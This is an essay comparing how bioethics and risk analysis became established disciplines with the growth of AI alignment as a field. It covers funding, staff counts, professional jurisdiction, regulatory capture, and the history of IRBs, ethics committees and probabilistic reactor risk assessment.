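# What the histories of risk analysis and bioethics suggest for AI alignment as a discipline

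## What makes a field a discipline, and why compare alignment with these two?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend, and on checking that they do. It began around 2000 with a handful of people, mostly outside universities. As of late 2026, companies, universities, charities and government institutes all employ alignment researchers. Two older fields, bioethics and risk analysis, grew in a similar way. Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, and includes the advisory and review work that grew out of that study. Risk analysis assesses, explains and helps manage the chance and severity of harm. Both started in the 1960s and 1970s as small groups of scholars from different fields. Within about twenty years both had journals, societies and a place in law, and critics later accused both of serving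 the industries they reviewed.

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving and the largest funder of alignment, studied how young fields grow, partly to guide grants on risks from advanced AI. His report, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), focuses most on bioethics and does not cover risk analysis. Risk analysis is also a useful comparison because its practitioners estimate rare and severe failures in technology that private companies build, which is close to what alignment researchers try to do.

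### Three young fields

In the 1960s, dialysis machines and organ transplants gave American doctors choices their training had not prepared them for, such as which patients should get a scarce machine. Theologians, philosophers, lawyers and some physicians began to write about these choices full-time. The philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center in 1969. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened at Georgetown University in 1971 and within three years had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. In the account Muehlhauser finds most persuasive, bioethicists took on a role that organised medicine had left unfilled. Most people now encounter the field through the institutional review board (IRB), a US committee that must approve most research on human subjects before it starts, or through ethics consultation, the advice a hospital gives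 on a morally disputed case.

Risk analysis drew engineers, toxicologists, statisticians, psychologists and economists. Regulators wanted figures for reactor accidents that had never happened and for cancers too rare to show up in a small study, and no single science could supply them. Risk analysts distinguish risk assessment, which means estimating how likely and how large a harm is, from risk management, which means deciding what to do about it.

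Alignment has at least two starting points. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) dates from 2000, but most of the field's growth came much later. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) places the field's formal beginnings in the mid-2010s, as AI systems came into practical use. In 2016 a group of machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned a largely philosophical worry into five technical problems, including how to supervise a system whose work people cannot easily check. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley the same year.

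Institutionalization is the process by which a loose group of researchers gains lasting posts, funding, journals, training, standards and legal roles, in almost any order. Paid posts let people stay after the initial enthusiasm fades, and funders influence which questions they work on. Journals and societies give them somewhere to argue and a way to sort good work from bad. Training brings in newcomers who never knew the founders, credentials help outsiders judge whom to trust, and standards define how to do routine work. Legal duties go furthest because they oblige people to use the field's work whether or not they value it.

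| | Bioethics | Risk analysis | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First centre | 1969: Hastings Center | 1976: Decision Research, Oregon | 2000: MIRI |
| First society | 1970: Society for Health and Human Values | 1980: Society for Risk Analysis | 2024: International Association for Safe and Ethical AI |
| First journal | 1971: *Hastings Center Report* | 1981: *Risk Analysis* | No long-standing journal; papers go to machine-learning conferences and online |
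| First legal duty | 1974: US institutions with federal money for human research must have an IRB | 1980: the US Supreme Court's benzene ruling makes the workplace safety agency find a "significant risk" before it sets a limit | 2025: the EU's AI Act makes providers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce systemic risks |
| First credential | 2018: voluntary certificate for hospital ethics consultants | No general licence | No general licence |

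Deciding what came first is a judgement call in several of these cells, especially for risk analysis, where much early work was done in government laboratories and engineering departments. The order is still informative. Bioethics had a legal duty five years after its first centre, but no credential for almost half a century. Alignment got its first society 24 years after its first centre, and a legal duty a year after that. The duty falls on the companies that train models, and the law does not reserve the work for alignment researchers.

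### Discipline, profession and jurisdiction

A discipline is a field with its own questions, methods, training and means of judging work. A profession is an occupation that controls who may practise it and by what standards. By these definitions, medicine is both, while history is only a discipline, because historians can criticise a history book but can't control who writes one.

Alignment partly meets the first of these definitions, but it is weakest in how it judges work. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics and interviewed 17. Most agreed that studies of human subjects are valuable, though technical researchers tended to value them less. Respondents disagreed about which of these studies produce valid evidence. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric". The sample leans toward academics (71 percent) and people who attended one conference,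 so it is weak evidence of opinion inside AI companies.

Researchers disagree even about what "alignment" means. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. In their account, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. About 83 percent of collaborations were within one of the two groups. The groups may be less separate than that figure suggests, because the sorting relied on keywords and about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both.

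The idea of jurisdiction, a group's accepted claim to decide a given kind of question, is useful here because neither definition settles who gets to decide. The sociologist Andrew Abbott built a theory on it in *The System of Professions* (1988). Abbott studied the work itself, whereas earlier sociologists had mostly traced how an occupation acquires schools, associations and licences. He divided the work into diagnosis (identifying the kind of problem), inference (working out what follows when the answer is not obvious) and treatment. A group with a strong body of abstract knowledge can redescribe a neighbouring group's problem in its own terms and so take it over. Psychiatrists did this to the clergy in the early twentieth century, when they began to diagnose unhappiness that people had once brought to a minister.

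Groups press such claims in court, before the public and in the workplace, and can win in one while losing in another. A settlement may give a group full control, but the group may instead work under another's orders, as nurses long did under doctors, split the task, or only advise. Abbott treats professions as a system because one profession's gain is usually a neighbour's loss. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, also writes of jurisdiction when he asks why American medicine "lost jurisdiction" over medical ethics. For alignment, the contested question is whether a model is safe enough to train further or to release. Executives at the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, normally decide this. Alignment researchers advise them, which is one of the weaker settlements in Abbott's scheme.

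### Telling capture from agreement

Capture is a lasting shift in a reviewing body's judgments toward the interests of those it reviews. Critics often allege it, but it is hard to prove. When a reviewer approves nearly everything a company proposes, an outsider can't easily tell whether the company has captured the reviewer or simply done good work. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, therefore argues that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interests, and show that the industry acted to bring this about.

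The demand for proof of industry action is probably too strict for small fields, where hiring and funding can shift judgments without anybody planning it. A workable test can drop that demand and keep the comparison. Suppose an evaluator that depends on a developer's fees finds a model safe, and a competent evaluator with no stake in the result reviews the same evidence. One disagreement means little, but if the two keep disagreeing and the paid evaluator always favors the developer, the evidence no longer explains its verdicts. A second check is to compare cases where the evidence is similar but the company's interest differs, since an honest reviewer will treat them alike. A third is whether the reviewer changes their mind when unfavorable evidence appears, as someone who had agreed with the company on the merits would.

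A change of view in the industry's favour does not by itself show bias. A bioethicist might have opposed a procedure in 1975 and accepted it in 1995 because the feared harms never appeared. Testing for bias requires a second reviewer with access to the same evidence, but in alignment the developer controls access to the model. The test also detects only biased answers, so an AI company that chooses which questions its reviewers consider can get honest verdicts and still avoid the one it fears.

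### How many people work on alignment, and who pays them

The most detailed head count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, September 2025), estimates that there are about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. McAleese listed organisations, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn and published work, and then made what he called an "intuitive guess" at its size. The technical figure is the closer match to alignment, though it also includes security and forecasting groups.

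The count of 600 technical staff for September 2025 is probably too low. McAleese lists 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and he conceded that the first two figures could be underestimates. A commenter noticed that each revision had also raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true current number might be 50 to 100 percent higher, or 900 to 1,200. The counts for the early years are too high, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. His count for 2015 was around 50, but another commenter who was there remembered 30 at most. Growth since 2015 was therefore steeper than the 21 percent a year that McAleese fitted to the technical staff numbers. Even at 21 percent, 600 people in September 2025 would become about 750 by the end of 2026.

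Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gave a looser figure for 2026 of a few thousand people focused on the most important challenges from AI. That group is wider than alignment. Of the 9,634 people in Roytburg and Miller's collection of papers who had written only on safety, 1,233 had written more than one paper. The field has several hundred members if one counts only committed researchers, or several thousand if one counts occasional ones. It is also young, since respondents to the survey by Bo and colleagues had worked in the area for 4.4 years on average, though the respondents included ethics researchers.

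Funding has grown faster than the number of people in the field. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. A $160 million grant went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

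Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant platform Manifund last updated on November 1, gives estimates for thirteen funders:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
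| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders together | about $32 million | about $138 million |

The 2026 column totals roughly $1.85 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient. This total is uncertain, partly because some money appears twice, because one funder passes it to another. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own $351 million because Manifund added up two public lists of grants, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess based on its announced plans, and by November the foundation had not published a list of the grants behind it. Many of the commitments also pay for several years of work. The table leaves out what frontier developers spend on their own safety staff, who make up about 90 of the 600 technical people on McAleese's list.

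The money behind these funders comes from few people. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money, and Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn together financed the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet attracted many new wealthy donors. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that a good deal of both Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth depends on AI. If so, a crash in AI valuations would also shrink the field's budget.

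### What Muehlhauser found about young fields

Muehlhauser drew candidates from Open Philanthropy's earlier work on the history of philanthropy, an almanac of American giving, colleagues' suggestions and his own knowledge. He then chose cases based on how much they resembled the AI risk field, as his organisation saw it in mid-2016, and how good the available sources were. His announcement, *New Report on Early Field Growth* (2017), lists eight cases. Four are political or intellectual movements: neoliberalism, environmentalism, animal advocacy and the conservative effort to change American law. The others are bioethics, geriatrics, molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later).

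His main finding is that funders have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centers, and that these often work. Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to law, is a good example. The legal scholar Henry Manne ran economics seminars for law professors and judges, and by 1990 about 40 percent of US federal judges had attended one. In the 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation paid for programs at elite law schools, and other schools felt they had to keep up.

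Bioethics was cheap compared with alignment today. Muehlhauser estimates that $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s probably played a major part in remaking medical ethics. Even adjusted generously for inflation, that sum is less than the $352 million Coefficient committed to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026 alone. Muehlhauser also thinks the early funders of bioethics "got lucky" in how much their money achieved.

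Two of the other cases are relevant to capture. Neoliberal economists patiently cultivated academics and writers, but Muehlhauser suspects the biggest reason for their success was that their proposals suited large companies, which could pay to spread them. A field whose advice costs companies money cannot count on that help. The first conservative public-interest law firms in the United States depended on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever a government favour suited their own firms. In a 1980 report, Michael Horowitz urged conservative donors to reduce that dependence, and many changed what they funded.

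This evidence is thin, as Muehlhauser readily acknowledges. He calls his summary of bioethics "a gross oversimplification" that might be substantially wrong, and he trusts his shorter case studies less. He studied only eight cases and chose most of them knowing how they had turned out. They include two fields that barely grew, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, but estimating how often the obvious methods work would also require cases of fields that held workshops, endowed chairs and still disappeared. Participants also wrote much of the history. Muehlhauser's account of the Hastings Center relies on Callahan, who co-founded it, and his general history of bioethics relies on Albert Jonsen, who served on the national commission that wrote the field's early principles. The study also came from a funder, which had an interest in finding that funding works.

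Success in these cases also means growth and influence. Muehlhauser thinks bioethics has indisputably influenced medicine, but leaves open whether that influence was good.

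## How did bioethicists gain authority over medical ethics?

In 1966 American doctors still decided among themselves what counted as ethical medicine. In 1974 Congress set up a national commission on research ethics and gave researchers a minority of the seats. By the end of the 1980s most American hospitals had an ethics committee. *The History of Bioethics* (Stevens 2014) quotes the historian David Rothman, who wrote that medical decision-making had become "everybody's business".

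### Conferences, a scandal and the first centres

Doctors and scientists were the first to ask for outside help. In 1957 an international congress of anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII when they should resuscitate a patient and when they could stop. He answered that they need not use extraordinary means, and left it to doctors to say when a patient had died. Geneticists who met at Ohio Wesleyan University in 1963 were thinking about the atomic bomb. Guido Pontecorvo told them that physicists' experience with nuclear energy had taught biologists that they had a duty to inform society about their work. Salvador Luria thought scientists might even have a responsibility to drop research that clearly led to evil uses. Albert Jonsen, one of the founders of bioethics, called the 1960s "the decade of conferences" because there were so many of these meetings.

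In June 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about 22 studies that he judged unethical. In one, doctors injected live cancer cells into elderly hospital patients. In another, researchers infected children with hepatitis at Willowbrook, a New York institution for the intellectually disabled. Beecher doubted that patients could often give fully informed consent, and thought a conscientious investigator was their best protection.

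In February 1966 the US Public Health Service began requiring institutions that applied for its research grants to have a committee of the investigator's colleagues review any study on human subjects before it began. Institutional review boards (IRBs) grew out of these committees, so administrators had created bioethics' best-known institution before the first bioethics centre opened.

The centres followed within five years, and a small group of funders paid for them. The list below combines details from Stevens, Muehlhauser and Horton (2020), whose *A (Un)Natural Alliance* is a history of the Institute on Human Values in Medicine.

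| Centre or programme | Started | Early funders |
|---|---|---|
| Hastings Center | 1969 | A loan from Callahan's mother, then John D. Rockefeller III, Elizabeth Dollard, the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities |
| Society for Health and Human Values | 1970 | Russell Sage Foundation |
| Kennedy Institute of Ethics | 1971 | Kennedy Foundation |
| Institute on Human Values in Medicine | 1971 | National Endowment for the Humanities |
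| Medical ethics programme, Harvard School of Public Health | 1972 | Kennedy Foundation |
| Medical ethics programme, University of Wisconsin | 1973 | Kennedy Foundation |

The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, funded bioethics before the government had any official use for bioethicists. Depending on one funder was risky, and the Institute on Human Values in Medicine closed in 1981 after losing the endowment's money.

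The Hastings Center's founders turned down university affiliation and at first refused corporate money, to stay independent. The Center's budget doubled every year until 1974 and reached $1 million in 1977. But public funders had their own demands. In 1971 a contact at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare warned the Center that administrators would take little interest in analysis that didn't also resolve problems. In 1975 the National Institutes of Health refused to renew a grant on genetics, partly because its reviewers found the proposal "antitechnological" and partly because the Center had not produced guidelines for screening agencies.

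The Center settled into writing guidelines for technologies it assumed would go ahead. It published advice on how to run mass genetic screening, but declined to join a lawsuit Black groups had brought against compulsory sickle-cell tests for schoolchildren. Stevens attributes this partly to funding. The founders also wanted to avoid splitting their fellows and to be known as non-ideological, and these motives are hard to separate. By the mid-1970s, officials had an organisation whose advice they could use.

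### Congress and the courts

Senator Walter Mondale proposed a national commission on health science and society in 1968. Surgeons, geneticists and psychiatrists testified against it, and the bill stalled.

In July 1972 the Associated Press exposed the Tuskegee study. Since 1932 the Public Health Service had followed about 600 Black men in Alabama, roughly 400 of whom had syphilis, to observe the effects of the untreated disease. Its doctors kept withholding penicillin after the drug had become the standard cure. Peter Buxtun, a former employee of the service, had complained internally for years before he gave the story to a reporter.

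Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which made IRBs a legal requirement and created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. No more than five of the commission's eleven members could be researchers. It was weaker than Mondale's because it could only make recommendations, could consider only human experimentation, and would close after about four years. But the Act also required the department's secretary to publish each recommendation and publicly explain any refusal, which made the commission awkward to ignore. Congress also asked the commission to identify the principles that should govern such research, which it did in the Belmont Report.

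Some of the lawyers closest to the issue were unimpressed. Jay Katz, who had wanted a permanent national board, called its rejection "a subterfuge" that hid the conflict between research subjects' interests and scientific progress. George Annas complained that the commission assumed that research is good, that experiments almost never hurt anyone, and that boards dominated by researchers can protect subjects.

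Hospitals came under pressure from the courts. Karen Ann Quinlan, a 21-year-old in New Jersey, stopped breathing in 1975 and never regained consciousness. Her father asked her doctors to disconnect the ventilator, and they refused. In 1976 the state's supreme court ruled that it could be disconnected if her doctors saw no reasonable chance of her returning to a conscious state and a hospital "ethics committee" agreed. Nobody who took part would then face civil or criminal liability. The judges had taken the idea of a committee from a law review article by a paediatrician, and the task they gave it, confirming a prognosis, was a medical one. Few hospitals had such a committee, but the promise of immunity gave them a good reason to set one up.

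A second national body, usually called the President's Commission, worked from 1980 to 1983 on a broader range of issues, including the definition of death and access to care. Its 1983 report on life-sustaining treatment encouraged hospitals to form ethics committees, and an appendix contained a model bill that states could copy. The American Medical Association (AMA) had opposed the idea of these committees.

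In 1981 the President's Commission also recommended that all federal agencies adopt the same rules for research on human subjects. In 1991 fifteen departments and agencies adopted what is now called the Common Rule. Under it, an institution that uses their money for human research must first get approval from a board. The board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one from outside the institution. None of them has to be a bioethicist. Bioethicists had helped write the principles behind the Common Rule, but the local boards that applied it were made up largely of scientists.

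### How fast did bioethics spread?

Muehlhauser takes his figures for the field's growth from Robert Baker's *Before Bioethics* (2013). Several look less reliable when compared with other accounts of the surveys.

Baker is right about where medical schools started. In 1972, 94 of 102 American medical schools replied to a survey. None required a course in medical ethics, and 15 taught no medical ethics. Two years later, according to *Bioethics Education*, an encyclopedia entry on the teaching of doctors, 97 of 107 responding schools taught some medical ethics, but only six required it.

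Baker then reports that by 1984, 84 percent of schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics. *Bioethics Education* gives the same percentage, but takes it from a 1985 study and applies it to schools with "some form of human values curricula" in the first two years. The two are almost certainly the same statistic, and the looser description fits the later evidence better. In 1989 only 43 of 127 schools, about a third, reported a separate required course in medical ethics. By 2000 the figure was 46 of 125, although 104 schools taught ethics within another required course. So most medical students came to study ethics, but usually in a few sessions of a course on something else.

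Baker cites a survey for 2008 in which all 59 medical schools required bioethics. Persad, Elder and colleagues sent their questionnaire to all 125 American medical schools, so the 59 are fewer than half. Schools that taught bioethics were probably also more willing to answer.

Sources also disagree about when hospital ethics committees became common and when they became required. In Baker's account, 4.3 percent of hospitals with more than 200 beds had a committee in 1983, 60 percent of hospitals had one by 1985, and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began to require a committee or its equivalent in 1988. *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* (Aulisio, 2016) puts the early figure at 1 percent of all hospitals, which is compatible with Baker's if small hospitals rarely had one, but it dates the rise above 60 percent to the late 1980s. *The Status of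 Hospital Ethics Committees in Pennsylvania* (1998) attributes the 60 percent figure to a 1989 national survey. *Successes and Failures of Hospital Ethics Committees* (McGee, Spanogle and Penny) dates the accreditation rule to 1992. Baker may have had in mind a 1988 requirement that hospitals have a policy on withholding resuscitation.

The later dates are more believable, because a rise from 4 to 60 percent in two years would be extraordinary for any new hospital committee. They imply that the spread took about six years. On either dating, most hospitals had formed a committee before their accreditor required one. Bernt, Clark and colleagues attribute the growth to the Quinlan case, the President's Commission and later disputes over dying patients and disabled newborns. The accreditor's rule had its main effect on the remaining hospitals, and Aulisio puts the share with committees at over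 90 percent by the late 1990s.

Teaching gave bioethicists more lasting influence than the committees did. As long as no school required medical ethics, publishers had no reason to produce a textbook on it. When schools began to hire teachers, the available textbook was *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. New doctors and committee members learned to discuss cases in its vocabulary, and few learned the AMA's.

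### Baker's explanation: a vacuum of authority

In *Before Bioethics*, Robert Baker traces American medicine's loss of jurisdiction over medical ethics to the AMA, which had adopted a detailed code of ethics in 1847. According to *Robert Baker, Before Bioethics*, a review by the historian James Mohr, the trouble began when a group around Nathan Smith Davis took over the code late in the century. The group used a clause limiting which healers a doctor could consult to drive out rivals, including well-educated homoeopaths. But it let state and local societies decide for themselves whether to recognise Black doctors. Members eventually revolted, and in 1903 the AMA turned its code into a set of standards that each doctor could interpret alone. This arrangement lasted into the 1970s.

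When ventilators and dialysis machines arrived, the AMA had not made authoritative rulings on ethics for half a century. It was also busy fighting Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, and resisting racial integration. Judges, legislators and officials needed answers that organised medicine would not give, so they turned to what Baker calls a "hodgepodge" of former theologians, lawyers, philosophers and humanistic clinicians. He compares the AMA's silence to Prohibition, which let cola makers take over the drinks trade.

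A vacuum let outsiders in, but it doesn't explain why they stayed. Mohr, following Baker, says they stayed because their advice "worked" for everybody. Doctors could carry on without a damaging internal fight, hospitals got some legal cover, and the public felt protected. The review also credits bioethicists with inventing the concept of brain death, which is too generous because a Harvard committee chaired by Beecher proposed the criteria in 1968, and ten of its thirteen members were doctors. American medicine could evidently still answer a hard moral question when a prestigious school took it on.

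A bigger problem with Baker's account is the word "abdication". Rothman found that medical leaders "fought doggedly" to keep their authority, and the testimony against Mondale's commission supports him. Both accounts can be true, since a profession can oppose outside rules while offering none of its own, but then the doctors lost their authority in a fight and did not simply give it up. Mohr also notes that Baker says almost nothing about how the codes affected ordinary doctors. If most of them ignored the 1847 code, the AMA gave up less in 1903 than Baker supposes.

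### Scandal, technology and the state

Many histories of bioethics begin with scandal. Stevens objects that the Tuskegee study became public in 1972, after the Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute had opened. She suspects historians of assuming that whatever came first was the cause. Her objection holds for the field's founding but not for its legal standing. Mondale's proposal had failed for four years before the Tuskegee revelations, and a narrower version passed within two years of them. Scandal seems to have mattered most because it let politicians overrule doctors.

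Baker has since given more weight to the people who exposed the scandals. The heroes of his later book, *Making Modern Medical Ethics*, are dissenters and whistleblowers, including civil rights leaders and feminists. This is consistent with the view that bioethicists filled a vacuum. Buxtun and Beecher showed that doctors were not policing themselves, and because the AMA stayed silent, someone else would have to police them.

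New technology, such as dialysis machines and ventilators, raised ethical questions in medicine. This explains when bioethicists gained authority, but not why they, rather than doctors, came to answer those questions. European hospitals bought the same machines, as Baker stresses, but European doctors kept their authority for longer.

Stevens herself prefers to start with what governments and research institutions needed. In the 1960s, popular writers such as Lewis Mumford asked who controlled science and for whose benefit. Bioethicists asked a narrower question, how to use a given technology properly, and regulators could turn their answers into forms or committees. The sociologist John Evans found the same narrowing in the debate over human genetic engineering. Scientists who feared that Congress might rule on the goals of their work pressed for advisory committees, and those committees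 no longer treated doing no genetic engineering at all as an option.

The Hastings Center's early experience with its funders supports this account. So does Congress's instruction to the National Commission to find principles for conducting research, which presumed that the research would continue. Stevens admits that historians have not yet done the archival work to establish the account more widely. The account is also incomplete without something like Baker's vacuum, because a state that wants usable advice on medical ethics would normally ask doctors first.

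### Britain had no vacuum, for a while

Britain's counterpart to Beecher was Maurice Pappworth, a London physician whose 1967 book *Human Guinea Pigs* described many dangerous experiments, a large number of them in British hospitals. That year the Royal College of Physicians recommended that hospitals set up committees to review research, and doctors ran most of these committees. Parliament created no national commission. The National Health Service also rationed dialysis by quietly keeping it from older patients, and according to Baker, no bioethicist challenged it over this. Britain had a comparable scandal and the same technology as the United States but a different result, apparently because the medical profession's own institutions responded.

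The comparison favours Baker less once it includes the events after 1979 that Duncan Wilson describes in *The Making of British Bioethics* (2014). In the BBC's 1980 Reith Lectures, the lawyer Ian Kennedy argued that doctors were making moral decisions that others should help make. Margaret Thatcher's government distrusted self-regulating professions and wanted outsiders to hold them to account. In 1982, four years after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation, ministers asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair the inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research. Most of the inquiry's recommendations became law in 1990, in an act that set up a licensing authority that no doctor or embryo researcher may chair.

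In Wilson's account, many British doctors and scientists came to welcome outside oversight because it reassured the public and so protected their work. Mohr gives a similar explanation for why bioethics lasted in America.

So outsiders did not need a vacuum to gain authority over medical ethics. British doctors had kept control of it, but within about fifteen years of Pappworth's book they were sharing it with outsiders because the government wanted them to. The AMA's silence probably made the American change earlier and more complete. We can't conclude much more from two countries, particularly when one has a national health service and the other has private hospitals that worry constantly about lawsuits.

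### Is there a vacuum in AI?

Frontier AI developers have behaved much more like the Royal College of Physicians than the AMA. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had six authors, four of whom worked at Google or OpenAI. Anthropic published a constitution for its models in 2023, and OpenAI published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, in 2024. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, led much of the work on its model's character. Because these companies have not abandoned the question of how their models should behave, outsiders will find it harder to take over than American bioethicists found medical ethics.

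The gap is larger between companies. After 1903 each American doctor interpreted the profession's standards alone, and each developer now writes, interprets and revises its own standards. The Frontier Model Forum, which four developers founded in 2023, shares research and publishes good practice, but it can't make a member delay a release. No one has an accepted claim to decide whether companies should build much more capable systems at all. A legislature that wants an authoritative answer from the industry on these questions will get several different answers, which is roughly the position American officials were in around 1970.

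Britain's history suggests that developers could lose some control if a government decides that self-regulation is no longer enough, even where they have no gap to fill. The government could easily find advisers, since most of the technical researchers on McAleese's 2025 list work outside the frontier developers. But these researchers have less access to what they would be judging than outsiders in medicine had. A philosopher could form a view of the Quinlan case from the court's published opinion, whereas an outside alignment researcher usually needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

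## How did risk analysis enter law and regulation?

Bioethicists had to take over their subject from doctors, but risk analysts had an easier start because new American laws required government agencies to estimate how much harm a reactor or a chemical might do, and no established profession knew how. By 1983 risk analysts had one method for reactor accidents and another for toxic chemicals, and a Supreme Court ruling had made it hard for one major agency to regulate without risk analysis.

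### Why agencies needed numbers

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated American nuclear power, published an estimate that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. It called such an accident very unlikely but admitted that nobody knew how unlikely. A 1965 update estimated worse consequences because reactors had grown, and the AEC kept it private. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two attempts to add probabilities to the update. One contractor had so little operating data that it could only conclude that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which could mean two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The other estimate relied partly on judgment, and even its most pessimistic figure implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one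 accident.

At first engineers could avoid the question, because they expected the containment building to hold no matter what happened inside it. In 1966 experts realised that in the large new reactors a melted core might break through. The physicist Alvin Weinberg said that from then on the industry had to argue that a severe accident was possible but too improbable to worry about. Estimates of how unlikely it was varied enormously. General Electric put the odds of one kind of shutdown failure at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while the AEC's staff thought shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 attempts. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities".

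The law then made the question urgent. The National Environmental Policy Act, signed in January 1970, required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects, including the nuclear plants they licensed. The AEC left the worst accidents out of its statements because it judged their chance to be about 1 in 100 million. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted that figure supported by more than judgment. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the AEC had to consider a wider range of hazards. A senator was also asking for the unpublished update.

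Chemicals raised a similar problem. Deisler and Schwing recall in *History of the Society for Risk Analysis Through the Year 2000* that the National Cancer Institute tested many chemicals on animals, usually at doses up to the highest the animals could tolerate. So many caused cancer that people joked about the "carcinogen of the week". The tests could not show the effects of the far lower doses that most people were exposed to. Agencies could hardly ban every chemical that caused cancer in animals, so they needed a way to rank them. McDaniels and Small write in *Risk Analysis and Society* that the EPA issued its first formal guidelines on cancer risk in 1976, four years before risk researchers founded the Society for Risk Analysis.

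### How safe is safe enough?

Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, had already proposed a common scale for such hazards. In a 1969 article in *Science*, "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", he treated past behaviour as evidence of the risks people accept. He calculated deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as driving, flying and hunting, and compared them with the money people spent on or gained from each. He concluded that people accept risks they choose that are about 1,000 times as great as those others impose on them, and that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit. By his measure, nuclear power was safer than almost any other technology.

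The weak point in Starr's method is that it infers acceptance from behaviour. Road deaths show what people put up with given the cars and information they have, but they might well choose something safer if it were available. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people directly about hazards, and found that dread and unfamiliarity explained much of how they judged them. Starr also had a side in the argument, since he thought excessive caution among nuclear experts had produced "nuclear hypochondriacs". But his common scale appealed to the AEC, which wanted to show the public that reactors were safer than aeroplanes.

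### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the chance and consequences of a major reactor accident. Saul Levine of the AEC ran the project day to day. It took about 60 people three years and cost $4 million. No American commercial reactor of the type the team studied had ever melted its fuel, so they had no accidents to count. Instead, they estimated how often accidents would happen by combining the failure probabilities of a reactor's parts, using records of how often pumps and valves had failed. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment.

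It uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. Every path through the tree is a possible accident. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Analysts multiply the failure probabilities of two independent parts if both must fail, and add them if either failure would be enough. Adding is sufficiently accurate when both probabilities are small.

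In a hypothetical reactor, a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years. Two backup pumps each fail once in 100 attempts, and either can cool the core alone. If the pumps fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts, so a burst pipe melts the core once in 10 million years. If they share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000, and a meltdown becomes about 11 times as likely. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a single fault a common-cause failure. An analyst who misses it will underestimate the risk, however good the data on the pumps. An AI developer would make the same mistake by counting three monitoring systems as independent when all three run on the same model.

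The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by 1980. This was much higher than the one in a million that nuclear experts had usually quoted. It also found that a typical meltdown would probably kill nobody. Most of the danger came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, whereas regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe.

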